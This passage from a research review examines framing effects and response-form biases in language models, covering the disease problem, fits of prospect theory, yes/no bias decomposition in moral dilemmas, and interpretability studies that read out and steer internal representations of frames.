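Without cards, every model shifted in the same direction as Tversky and Kahneman's students, whose answers differed by 50 points between frames. The models differ mainly in the loss frame, where GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still chose the sure option more than half the time, although prospect theory, with the parameter values measured in 1992, predicts the gamble.

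The effect was usually smaller when models could open cards, but this doesn't show that information made them less sensitive to wording. Most cards gave reasons against the gamble. In the outbreak problem, for example, the gamble takes effect two weeks late and has unknown side effects. A model that gambled in the loss frame therefore had new reasons, unrelated to the wording, to switch to the sure option. The format also differed, because models with cards answered in two steps instead of one.

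The cards also exposed models to both descriptions. The Benefits card stated what each option could save, and the Worst case card stated what it could lose. At the four-card limit, GPT-4o-mini opened the Benefits card in 86% of its conversations and the Worst case card in 95%, so it must have seen both in at least 81%. Yet its framing effect was larger than it was without cards. Seeing both descriptions evidently did not cancel the frame of the question for this model, just as complete descriptions did not for DeKay's participants.

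For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the effect that remained with cards came from one version of one problem, in which "400 people will die for certain". GPT-4.1 took the sure option in 66 of 90 conversations with that version and in at least 89 of 90 with every other version. This part of the effect may come from a difference in content between the problem's two versions. The story describes an outbreak expected to "affect" 600 people, not to kill them, so a reader of the gain frame could suppose that many of the 400 who are not "saved" will recover.

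### Whether reasoning removes the effect

All six of those models answered directly, whereas reasoning models write out intermediate steps first. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) conclude in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* that reasoning models are largely insensitive to framing. They gave three pairs of gambles to 20 models and 360 people. The reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, nearly always chose the option with the higher expected value. The conversational models were much less consistent, and their choices were affected by the order of the options, the frame and a request for an explanation. Comparisons between pairs of related models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning causes the difference.

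However, this experiment did not test framing in the sense of the disease problem. Its loss versions replaced winning with losing, so they described different outcomes. In one pair, people and models chose between an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and a certain 3,500, and then between an 80% chance of losing 5,000 and a certain loss of 3,500. Ge and colleagues measured consistency as

1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|,

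where p is the share of choices going to a given option. Someone who takes the sure gain and then gambles on the loss, as prospect theory predicts, has a p for the sure option of 1 and then 0, and gets a perfect score. Someone who takes the sure option both times scores zero. This may be why Ge and colleagues found, to their surprise, that people were less sensitive to the frame than conversational models were.

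Their results do show that reasoning models choose the option with the higher expected value when the options differ. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in *Sparks of Rationality* when they turned on a model's "thinking" mode. One small model, Qwen3-4B, switched abruptly from the sure option to the gamble at about the point where the gamble's expected value became higher.

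But maximising expected value gives no answer when the expected values are equal, as they are in the disease problem. A model can calculate them correctly and then choose based on how the options are described. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, quotes a similar example from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In one conversation about a territorial dispute, o3 calculated that all three options had an expected value of 0.5 and chose a moderate risk, citing deterrence. In another, it made the same calculation and chose to negotiate because that was safe.

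Reasoning models do change their answers with the framing in other tests. Zhang and colleagues asked seven models for advice in 240 situations, such as whether to accept a treatment. They stated the same probability either as a chance of success or as a chance of not succeeding (the loss frame), and the models could answer yes, no or uncertain. The frame changed the answer in 33% of cases for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both reason before answering, and in 23% for Gemini 3 Flash. Across all the models, only 0.6% of cases switched between yes and no. In 92% of the changes, the loss frame moved the advice from yes to uncertain or from uncertain to no. The wording mostly moved models between uncertainty and a definite answer, in a consistent direction.

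Reasoning therefore seems to reduce framing effects much more when the numbers favour one option than when they don't. The newest models in these experiments, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, are no longer the most capable available, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

### Different scenarios and bare mathematics

Payne gave five models seven scenarios of his own, each with a safe option, a moderate risk and a high risk of equal expected value. The direction of the framing effect depended on the scenario. In a championship game, the models chose the riskiest tactic in 86% of loss-frame decisions and 1% of gain-frame decisions. In a career problem, the effect reversed, and they took the safe job in 87% of loss-frame decisions and 42% of gain-frame decisions. In a business merger, the frame made almost no difference.

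Some of this variation comes from differences in the facts. The team is level in the gain frame and 15 points behind in the loss frame, and a coach who is losing has good reason to take risks. The career problem also differs in its facts, with an industry in decline in one frame and emerging opportunities in the other. The border dispute comes closer to describing one situation in two ways, because the options stay nearly the same while the introduction emphasizes either a threat or an opportunity. The models chose to negotiate in 68% of gain-frame decisions and 25% of loss-frame decisions in that dispute. Extended thinking made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4, whose framing effect fell from 0.64 to 0.56 on a scale of risk from 0 to 2.

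Payne also reduced the problem to mathematical notation, and the effect disappeared. GPT-4o and o3 called the options equally good in 396 of 400 answers. He infers that the bias comes from the language of the scenarios. But the notation included the instruction V(Δ) = Δ, which makes the value of a change equal to its size. This rules out the curved value function that prospect theory uses to explain framing, so the models gave the correct solution to the problem as written. When a second version forced them to pick one option, they took the certain one in all 399 valid answers, regardless of the frame. That result is more informative, because V(Δ) = Δ left them free to choose either option.

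### Prospect theory fitted to models

Researchers have also tried to measure the values that prospect theory would attribute to a model, but the results depend heavily on the method. Ge and colleagues fitted four parameters to each model's choices. For GPT-5.1, they estimated the exponent of the value function at 0.87, which implies caution about gains, but their 95% interval runs from 1.28 to 1.35, which implies risk-seeking. For people, the exponent was 0.87 in one version of the theory and 0.04 in another. Three pairs of gambles are too few to determine these parameters, so a good fit is little evidence that a model has those values.

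Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, used many more choices, with wins and losses from £0.20 to £12. Prospect theory described the choices of eight out of nine models better than its rivals did, but the models showed little loss aversion, with coefficients from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with 2.25 for the students Tversky and Kahneman tested in 1992. Tak and colleagues also found little loss aversion in Qwen3-4B, and its values and probability weights were close to linear. A model with linear values and weights should be indifferent in the disease problem under either frame, so prospect theory could not explain a framing effect in such a model.

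Two of Marks and Vollberg's models also appear in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, where expected value had little effect on their choices. GPT-4o-mini gambled in 54% of the trials in which the gamble was worth less than the sure option. Llama 4 Maverick gambled in 32% of trials when the gamble was worth more and 23% when it was worth less. Framing effects with cards stayed largest in these two models, and GPT-4o-mini's advice was also the most sensitive to wording in Zhang and colleagues' test. Among people, accountants and reflective students were as susceptible to framing as others. The models look different, and closer to what a sceptic would expect, but two models can't establish a pattern.

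### Outcomes rated one at a time and together

Marks and Vollberg's main experiment asked models to rate how winning or losing various sums would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. (The answers need not imply that models feel anything.) When each sum appeared in a separate prompt, the ratings barely depended on its size. The exponents of the value function ranged from 0.01 to 0.37, far below the 0.88 that Tversky and Kahneman found in people's choices. With an exponent of 0.88, a win of £12 counts for about 37 times as much as a win of 20 pence. With 0.37 it counts for about 4.5 times as much, and with 0.01 it counts for only 4% more, so the rating depends almost entirely on whether anything was won at all.

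Two models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated all the sums together in one list. Their exponents rose from 0.16–0.20 to 0.87–0.98, so the ratings became nearly proportional to the money. When the models rated sums one by one but could see their earlier ratings, the exponents were between these two ranges. The same progression appeared in a second task about share prices.

As in prospect theory, the models treated wins and losses as changes from a reference point, here zero, and each extra pound mattered less than the one before. But eight of the nine models rated gains more intensely than equal losses, the opposite of loss aversion. The diminishing effect of each extra pound nearly disappeared when the models saw the sums together, so it can't come from a fixed value function that a model applies everywhere. Marks and Vollberg conclude that models construct the valuation when asked. Since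 the change was repeatable, someone who thinks the models have attitudes could still argue that their valuations are tied to the question's format.

The near-step also resembles categorical gist, although Marks and Vollberg do not make this comparison. On this interpretation, a model that sees one sum alone treats it as "some money won" or "some money lost", and has to distinguish amounts only when it sees several.

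The resemblance does not extend to the ratings the models gave when they saw the amounts in a list. If the models had only moved from distinguishing "some or none" to distinguishing "more or less", they should have spread their ratings by rank. £2 was the tenth of 20 amounts, so its rating would have been about half that of £12. In the fitted curves, it was 17% to 21% of the rating for £12, close to the one-sixth ratio between the amounts themselves. The models were using the exact quantities. According to fuzzy-trace theory, people tend to do this only when simpler distinctions fail.

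The step could also come from how models use the rating scale rather than how they value money. A model that sees only one sum has no information about whether £12 is the largest or the smallest it will have to rate, so it may put any win near the top of the scale. Either way, step-like ratings don't explain the framing effect in choices, because a choice always presents at least two outcomes to compare.

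### Three explanations

Recall of the disease problem is unlikely to be the main cause of human-like framing effects in models, though it may enlarge the effect in familiar problems. The problem has appeared in many papers and textbooks, and the version closest to the original produced most of the effect that remained in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. But without cards, every model in that experiment showed an effect of at least 23 points under either pairing of topics with frames, including in problems about money, equipment and forests. Payne's scenarios were new and offered three options, and he argues that a model reciting "gamble more when losing" would not have reversed the effect in the career problem.

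A broader version of this explanation is that models reproduce the published findings of behavioural research. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) placed summaries of papers on loss aversion in the prompt and offered GPT-4o a series of bets. Its loss aversion coefficient was 1.79 after a paper reporting strong loss aversion and 1.04 after one reporting almost none. Models also copied the behaviour of a made-up group of 43 people as readily as that of 10,583. This shows that models can imitate a bias they have just read about, even when the text calls it a bias. However, the prompt told them to answer using only the information provided, which encourages imitation. Without a paper, GPT-4o's coefficient was 1.09. Loss aversion is among the best-known findings in this research, so a model that generally imitated what it had read should have shown much more of it.

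Models could instead have absorbed the patterns from ordinary human writing, in which people describe threats and opportunities and how they responded. In *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky (2025) took 1,000 real sentences, recast each in a positive or negative light and asked people and eleven models to judge the sentiment. Every model's responses correlated with people's at 0.52 or more, and the models could not have learned these answers from a famous problem. Marks and Vollberg found both the step-like ratings and the tilt towards gains in a model trained only to predict text, and they suggest that the tilt could arise because positive words are more common in human language.

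This explanation is very probably right about where the sensitivity comes from, since models learn what "saved" and "die" mean from text. But it doesn't establish how a model chooses. A model could have learned that certain phrases tend to precede cautious answers. Or it could have learned to represent what the options mean, for example that some people will certainly live, and to choose on that basis. Only the second would resemble the gist-based attitudes that fuzzy-trace theory attributes to people.

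The evidence is mixed on whether models respond to the meaning of a frame or to its wording. The effect carries over from people to money and forests, which supports the first explanation. But a response to meaning should also survive rewording, and the effect was less stable there. Without cards, its size differed between paraphrases by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. When Payne translated his border dispute into French, the difference between the frames in how often models negotiated fell from 42 points to 15. Some of these rewordings may have altered the meaning slightly, but differences this large suggest that particular phrases also affect the choices.

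### Removing parts of the gamble from a model's prompt

A sharper test would be to shorten the gamble, as in the experiments that separated prospect theory from fuzzy-trace theory in people. No published experiment appears to have tried this on a language model's own choices. The nearest work, *From Cognitive to Computational Modeling* (Mar and Liu, 2022), describes a program inspired by fuzzy-trace theory that reads a problem and predicts how people will answer. In the paper's worked example, the program places both gain-frame programmes in the category "life" and gives them equal scores, so it doesn't capture the contrast between some and none.

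The explanations make different predictions for such a test:

| What drives the model's choices | Zero component removed | Non-zero component removed |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the standard disease problem | Usual effect while the problem is recognisable | Usual effect while the problem is recognisable |
| Learned responses to the words "saved" and "die" | Usual effect | Usual effect |
| Prospect theory's values for gains and losses | Usual effect | Larger effect |
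| Categorical gist | No effect | Larger effect |
| A preference for the option with better news | No effect | Larger effect |

Prospect theory predicts a larger effect in the last column because the remaining part of the gamble has a value of zero, which is worse than a sure gain and better than a sure loss.

The instructions would have to supply the missing part of the gamble, as Reyna and Brainerd's did. The stories and numbers should also be new, because the human results have been in print for decades and a model could reproduce them too. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with an effect of 27 points, could show an increase clearly, whereas Llama 4 Maverick's effect of 79 points leaves little room for one.

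If the framing effect vanished without the zero component, that would count against explanations based on recall, learned responses to single words and prospect theory. It would not distinguish the gist account from the good-news account, because both make the same predictions here. Researchers could test those two against each other with sentences such as "400 people are not saved" and "200 people do not die", which reversed the effect in DeKay's participants. If a model follows good news, it should choose the sure option more often with the second wording.

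## Separating a language model's stance from the wording of the question

These tests all record an answer, usually a letter, a number or the word "yes". A model may favour one of these answers whatever the question is about, which is a response-form bias. A model with this bias can contradict itself without having any view on the matter, like a person who says yes to everything.

Language models sometimes give contradictory answers to opposite versions of a question, even when it has a right answer. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models both whether a text was toxic and whether it was non-toxic, and ran similar pairs of questions about truthfulness, grammar and harmful advice. GPT-5-mini contradicted itself in 5.7% of pairs on average, and the smallest Llama model did so in 66%. Llama models leaned slightly towards yes and OpenAI's towards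 no. The smallest Llama model's overall lean was only 0.2 percentage points, so it may also have misread the negations or leaned different ways on different tasks.

### Taking a pair of answers apart

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates these biases from a model's stance, its position on the matter itself. Huang gave ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 20 moral dilemmas on topics such as sacrificing some people to save others, redistributing money and assisted dying. In each dilemma, one option does harm or breaks a rule for a greater good, and the other keeps to the rule. Running the models with different amounts of reasoning made 23 configurations, which answered 1.35 million separate prompts. Some models refused to answer two of the dilemmas, so the main results use the other 18.

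Huang's first measure uses ratings instead of yes-or-no answers. The model rates how acceptable one course of action is, for instance from 0 to 10, and rates the alternative in a separate prompt. Huang converts both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracts the second from the first. A model that gives 7 out of 10 to breaking a rule and 4 to keeping it has a stance of 0.7 − 0.4 = +0.3. Each stance is an average over 24 versions of the question, which vary the scale, the wording, the end of the scale that means "acceptable" and the course being rated. Stances on different dilemmas covered most of the range from −1 to +1, while the versions of a single question typically varied by only about 0.14.

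The second measure uses pairs of yes/no questions that differ in one word, "approve" or "oppose". Write p₊ for the probability that the model supports the course when "yes" is the supporting answer, and p₋ for the probability that it supports the course when "no" is. Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

Here z is twice the average support minus 1, so it estimates the stance on a scale from −1 to +1. The difference, b, measures the pull towards "yes", or towards "no" if it is negative. Three invented models show how the two come apart:

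| Model | Support when asked "approve?" | Support when asked "oppose?" | z | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pull | 60% | 60% | +0.20 | 0 |
| Pull towards "no" | 30% | 90% | +0.20 | −0.60 |
| Pull towards "yes" | 95% | 5% | 0 | +0.90 |

On balance, the second model is slightly in favour of the course, but a researcher who asked only whether it approves would conclude that it is opposed. The third model may have no stance, or its tendency to answer "yes" may be so strong that a stance barely affects its answers. The ratings help to distinguish these cases.

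The order in which a prompt lists the answers can matter too, so Huang asked each question with "yes" first and with "no" first. Half the sum of the two values of b is the pull of the word, and half the difference is the pull of the position. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, b was −0.91 with "yes" first and about −0.48 with "no" first:

word: (−0.91 − 0.48) / 2 ≈ −0.70

position: (−0.91 + 0.48) / 2 ≈ −0.21

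Even then, a model that favors "yes" may favor the word itself or the act of affirming what the question asks. Huang therefore replaced "yes" and "no" with letters, so that A meant yes in half of the prompts and no in the other half, and again varied the verb and the order. Huang calls any remaining tendency to affirm whatever the question asks "verdict attachment."

### Different biases in different models

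Every configuration showed at least one response-form bias that was distinguishable from zero, or 20 of the 23 after a stricter correction for the number of comparisons. The kind of bias varied greatly:

| Configuration | b with "yes" first | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
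| Claude Sonnet 5, no reasoning | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum reasoning | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |

Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 leaned towards the word "no" and towards whichever answer came last. When they answered with letters, they showed almost no preference for either verdict, so their many "no" answers did not express disapproval. The exact figures for Sonnet 4.5 are less certain than the others because Huang's decoding rules could not classify about a fifth of its yes/no replies.

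GPT-5.6 Luna looks almost unbiased in ordinary yes/no questions. But when Huang labeled the answers with letters, numbers, or plus and minus signs, the model tended to affirm both that it approved of a course of action and that it opposed it. A general tendency to affirm should also produce extra yeses in ordinary questions, so either a bias against the word "yes" cancels it there, or the tendency depends on the labels.

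Luna's preference for affirming also depends on how the researcher reverses the question. Huang's main test changes only the verb. When Huang instead rewrote the whole question to ask about the opposite course of action, Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which was not distinguishable from zero, and a pull of −0.29 towards the word "no" appeared. The preference may therefore be partly a response to the verbs "approve" and "oppose".

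Reasoning reduced some of these biases. Sonnet 4.5's b shrank from −0.91 to −0.22 with a reasoning budget. Luna's verdict attachment fell to +0.22 at the highest reasoning setting, but its b on ordinary yes/no questions hardly changed, so a test using only those questions would have missed the improvement.

### Why bias is largest near a tie

The response-form biases mattered most on dilemmas where the model's ratings of the two courses were close. Huang describes this with the formula

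p± = 1 / [1 + e^−((θ ± m)/s)]

where θ is the stance from the ratings, m is the strength of the pull, and s is how gradually the model's answers change as its stance changes. Suppose m and s are both 0.3. If the model is evenly balanced (θ = 0), it supports the course 73% of the time in one form and 27% in the other, so b is 0.46. If it strongly favours the course (θ = 0.9), the figures are 98% and 88%, and b is only 0.10. The pull is equally strong in both cases, but a firm stance leaves it little room to change the answer.

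A model can show a small average bias because it resists the pull of an answer's word or position, or because it was rarely close to a tie between the options. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no pull from word or position. Gemini 3 Flash was close to a tie on only three, so its small average bias is weaker evidence that it resists the pull. Both options in the disease problem have the same expected value, which could put many models near a tie, where the form of the answer can affect the choice most.

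Huang tested the formula by predicting the biases of Haiku 4.5 on ten new dilemmas before examining its yes/no answers. The formula predicted an average word pull of −0.44, and the observed average was −0.49. Its predictions for individual dilemmas had a correlation of only 0.20 with the observed word pulls, so it describes this model's average much better than its answers to any one question.

### A stable stance without evidence of gist

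For 21 of the configurations, Huang also asked the models to state a decision in their own words, without giving them answer options. Two other models classified each decision. Both found a clear commitment in 97.5% of the 23,035 responses, and when both found one, they always agreed on which course the model had chosen. Within each configuration, Huang compared these decisions with the ratings across the dilemmas. The median correlation was 0.87, and the decisions correlated just as strongly with z.

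The agreement between the models' ratings, balanced yes/no answers and free-text decisions is strong evidence that they have a stance on the dilemmas as written. If a model had only habits of answering, its responses in these formats would be unlikely to agree. Real differences between models also appeared in more than one format. On a dilemma set in Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash rated the sacrificial course at +0.99, whereas the other models averaged −0.67. It gave high numbers when high meant acceptable and low numbers when low meant acceptable, and it chose the same course in free text.

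The stances were also fairly stable over time. When Huang repeated identical prompts, Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time after four weeks. Luna did so 85.6% of the time after three to fourteen days, but its average stance across the dilemmas moved by only 0.001. Opposite shifts on individual dilemmas could cancel out in that average, so the small change is weaker evidence of stability than the agreement between formats.

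These results don't show that the models choose by gist. Huang changed only the question at the end of each story, so the models always read the same description of who would live or die. A model could reach a stable stance by distinguishing "some" from "none", but also by adding up harms exactly, following a rule, or reproducing discussions of these dilemmas from its training data. The results also don't show that a stance is format-bound in the sense that matters for framing. To show that, researchers would have to balance out the form of the answer, describe the outcomes in two ways, and find that the stance itself changes.

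### Reading a frame inside a model

Evidence from inside a language model could help show what it represents when the framing of a question changes. The model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates long lists of numbers. Researchers can recover information from these numbers, such as whether a prompt describes a gain, which is called readout. They can also alter the numbers as the model runs to see whether its behaviour changes, which is called steering.

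People tend to gamble more after a loss on paper, such as a fall in the price of shares they still own, and less after they have settled the loss. One explanation is that settling a loss closes a mental account and resets the reference point. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) gave language models similar situations. The models' bets also changed with the description, but they did not follow the human pattern, since settled losses made the models bet more.

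The researchers then examined the internal activity of Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. Using 756 matched pairs of prompts, they averaged the activity at layer 18 separately for settled outcomes and for paper (unsettled) outcomes. Subtracting one average from the other gave a direction in the model's activity. Activity on new prompts lay further along this direction when the outcome was settled, including on prompts that another model had written. The separation was weaker on prompts that asked for a bet.

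If Gemma used this information to decide how much to bet, adding the direction to its activity should push the bets one way and subtracting it should push them the other. Walsh and Barkett tried both at several strengths on 648 prompts. The median change in the bet was always zero. The average bet, on a scale up to 1,000 Swiss francs, rose by 7 to 15 francs when they added the direction and by 12 when they subtracted it. Within matched pairs, a larger internal difference between the settled and paper versions did not predict a larger difference in the bet (r = 0.07).

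So a model can carry information about a frame without that information controlling its choice. But this null result doesn't show that Gemma's choices are unaffected by whether a loss is settled. To check the method, Walsh and Barkett steered the model while it classified outcomes as settled or on paper. Adding a similar direction raised the share classified as settled only from 14% to 20%, and accuracy stayed close to chance. If steering barely changes how the model classifies the loss, we can't expect it to change the bet. Steering also spoiled the format of many answers, and the main test covered only one layer of one small model. The information could affect choices through other layers, or in a form that a single direction doesn't capture.

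### When surface words explain the signal

A readout can also succeed just by spotting words, for instance if every gain prompt contains "saved" and every loss prompt contains "die". Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026) tested for this in *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*. They wrote 653 messages about emotional difficulties, reworded each in five ways, such as a clinical note or a request for guidance, and collected replies from seven small and medium-sized models. The rewording affected how often the replies overinterpreted the message.

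Bedoui and colleagues trained probes to predict this kind of reply from the models' internal activity. The probes reached 73% to 83% balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%, on a type of rewording absent from their training data. A simple program given only the words and word pairs in the prompts reached 89% to 94%. Surface wording therefore explains much of the signal, but the comparison doesn't show that it explains all of it, because the probes had the harder task of generalising to an unfamiliar type of rewording.

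Bedoui and colleagues also recorded the internal activity at the end of each reply, after the model had written it, so the probes may have detected traces of the reply rather than its cause. Steering away from over-interpreting replies reduced them in several models, particularly Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5B, although in some models they partly returned at higher steering strengths. The steering direction came from the difference between two kinds of reply, not two frames, so the result shows that researchers can alter a reply's style by changing the model's internal activity, but not that a representation of the frame produced that style.

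### Where flipped decisions appear

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, come closer to linking a frame to a decision. (This is not the team that studied contradictory judgments.) They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on dilemmas about morality, medical triage, law and family duties. They then reworded each dilemma to favour the option the model had first rejected, by stressing certain values, stressing short-term or long-term consequences, or making an option more vivid. Across the three types of frame, the decision changed in 22% to 32% of cases, depending on the model.

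Stressing values changed 36% to 47% of decisions, about twice as many as ordinary paraphrasing did, but vivid wording changed no more decisions than paraphrasing. Without the comparison to paraphrasing, the changes from vivid wording would have looked like a framing effect.

To find where the changes arise, Hwang and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the activity at each layer into scores for possible next words, as if the model had to answer at that point. In the middle to final layers, the scores for decisions that flipped diverged from the scores for decisions that didn't. This shows where the change becomes visible as a preference for one answer, but the frame may have affected earlier layers in a form that the method cannot translate into answer words. A flipped decision also has to show up by the last layer, because that layer produces the answer.

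The researchers also told the models to set aside urgency and vividness, pushed each model's internal activity towards a direction based on its description of its own values, and removed the four directions that time and vividness frames changed most. Together, these steps reduced the share of flipped decisions from 29% to 13% in Llama, from 32% to 21% in Qwen and from 22% to 18% in Mistral. For time frames in Llama, leaving out the removal step raised the share from 13% to 46%.

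This is better causal evidence than readout alone, but it doesn't identify an attitude. A model that was less sensitive to everything in the options would also change its decision less often. Some frames changed more than the description. One example turns a post with harmful ideology into either a danger to people or a contested idea that opens a debate, and a sensible reader could judge those two posts differently.

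### Choices that move while stated probabilities don't

To apply Wilder's test, researchers have to measure a model's expectations separately from its choices. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, did so in an experiment that used irrelevant pictures instead of frames. Eight GPT models repeatedly chose between a bond that paid $3 and a stock that either paid or lost $10. A good stock paid out 75% of the time and a bad one 25%, and the models had to work out from the stock's record which kind it was. Before each choice, the model saw a picture, such as a basketball player crying, and described what it brought to mind. Zheng told the models that the picture had nothing to do with the investment.

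If p is the probability that the stock is good, its expected payoff is 10p − 5 dollars. This exceeds $3 only when p is above 0.8, so a model maximizing expected payoff should choose the stock only then. The models' stated probabilities stayed close to the correct ones, but the models chose the stock more often than those probabilities justified, even when Zheng told them to base the decision only on those probabilities.

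Pictures with a more positive mood made the models choose the stock more often. Zheng divided the pictures into ten groups by mood, and each step up raised the share choosing the stock by 1.68 percentage points, or about 15 points from the lowest group to the highest. The stated probability rose by 0.03 points per step. The effect was weaker in the GPT-5 models.

The pictures therefore seem to have changed how the models acted on their expectations more than the expectations themselves. Timing may explain part of this difference, because the models chose right after describing the picture but stated a probability only after seeing how the stock had performed. When Zheng asked for the probability right after the picture, the picture shifted it slightly too. The models' descriptions also stayed in the conversation, and once Zheng accounted for how positive the descriptions were, the mood of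 the picture no longer had a significant effect of its own.

Zheng found a similar effect from training. A version of GPT-4o-mini trained on positive restaurant reviews chose the stock 51% of the time, compared with 42% for a version trained on negative ones. These shifts are predictable, but a choice that changes with the tone of restaurant reviews does not express a view about the stock.

### Evidence that would identify a format-bound attitude

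Identifying a format-bound attitude in a model would take several of these methods together, applied to the same gain and loss frames. The first step is to check that the frame moves the stance. Suppose two models each support the sure option 90% of the time in the gain frame and 50% in the loss frame when "yes" is the supporting answer. Reversing the question could show that they differ:

| Model | Frame | Support when "yes" supports | Support when "no" supports | z | b |
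|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Gain | 90% | 70% | +0.60 | +0.20 |
| First | Loss | 50% | 30% | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| Second | Gain | 90% | 50% | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Second | Loss | 50% | 90% | +0.40 | −0.40 |

The frame changes the first model's stance but not its response-form bias. In the second model, it changes only the tendency to answer "yes". If the first model's ratings and free-text decisions shift in the same way, and by more than ordinary paraphrases would shift them, the form of the answer probably doesn't explain the change.

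Researchers should then ask the model how many people it expects to survive under each programme, to rule out different expectations as the cause of its shift in stance. As with people, the shift should also carry over to new wordings with the same meaning and fit the model's other judgments.

A readout trained on the model's internal activity for some wordings should recognise the frame in other wordings that share none of the key words, and it should do better than a word-counting program on the same test. Researchers should record this activity before the model starts to answer. Steering the model along the direction the readout identifies should move its stance towards the sure option, and steering it the opposite way should move it towards the gamble, while a random change of the same size should do neither. The same steering should also change how the model describes the frame, because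 otherwise a null result would be as hard to interpret as Walsh and Barkett's.

A model could pass all of these tests without choosing by gist. To test for gist, researchers could find the direction in the model's activations that represents whether an option might save nobody, and remove it while the model reads the complete gamble. If the contrast between "some" and "none" drives the choice, the framing effect should disappear, as it does in people when the gamble's description omits the zero component. Removing a direction for pleasant and unpleasant wording should leave the effect in place.
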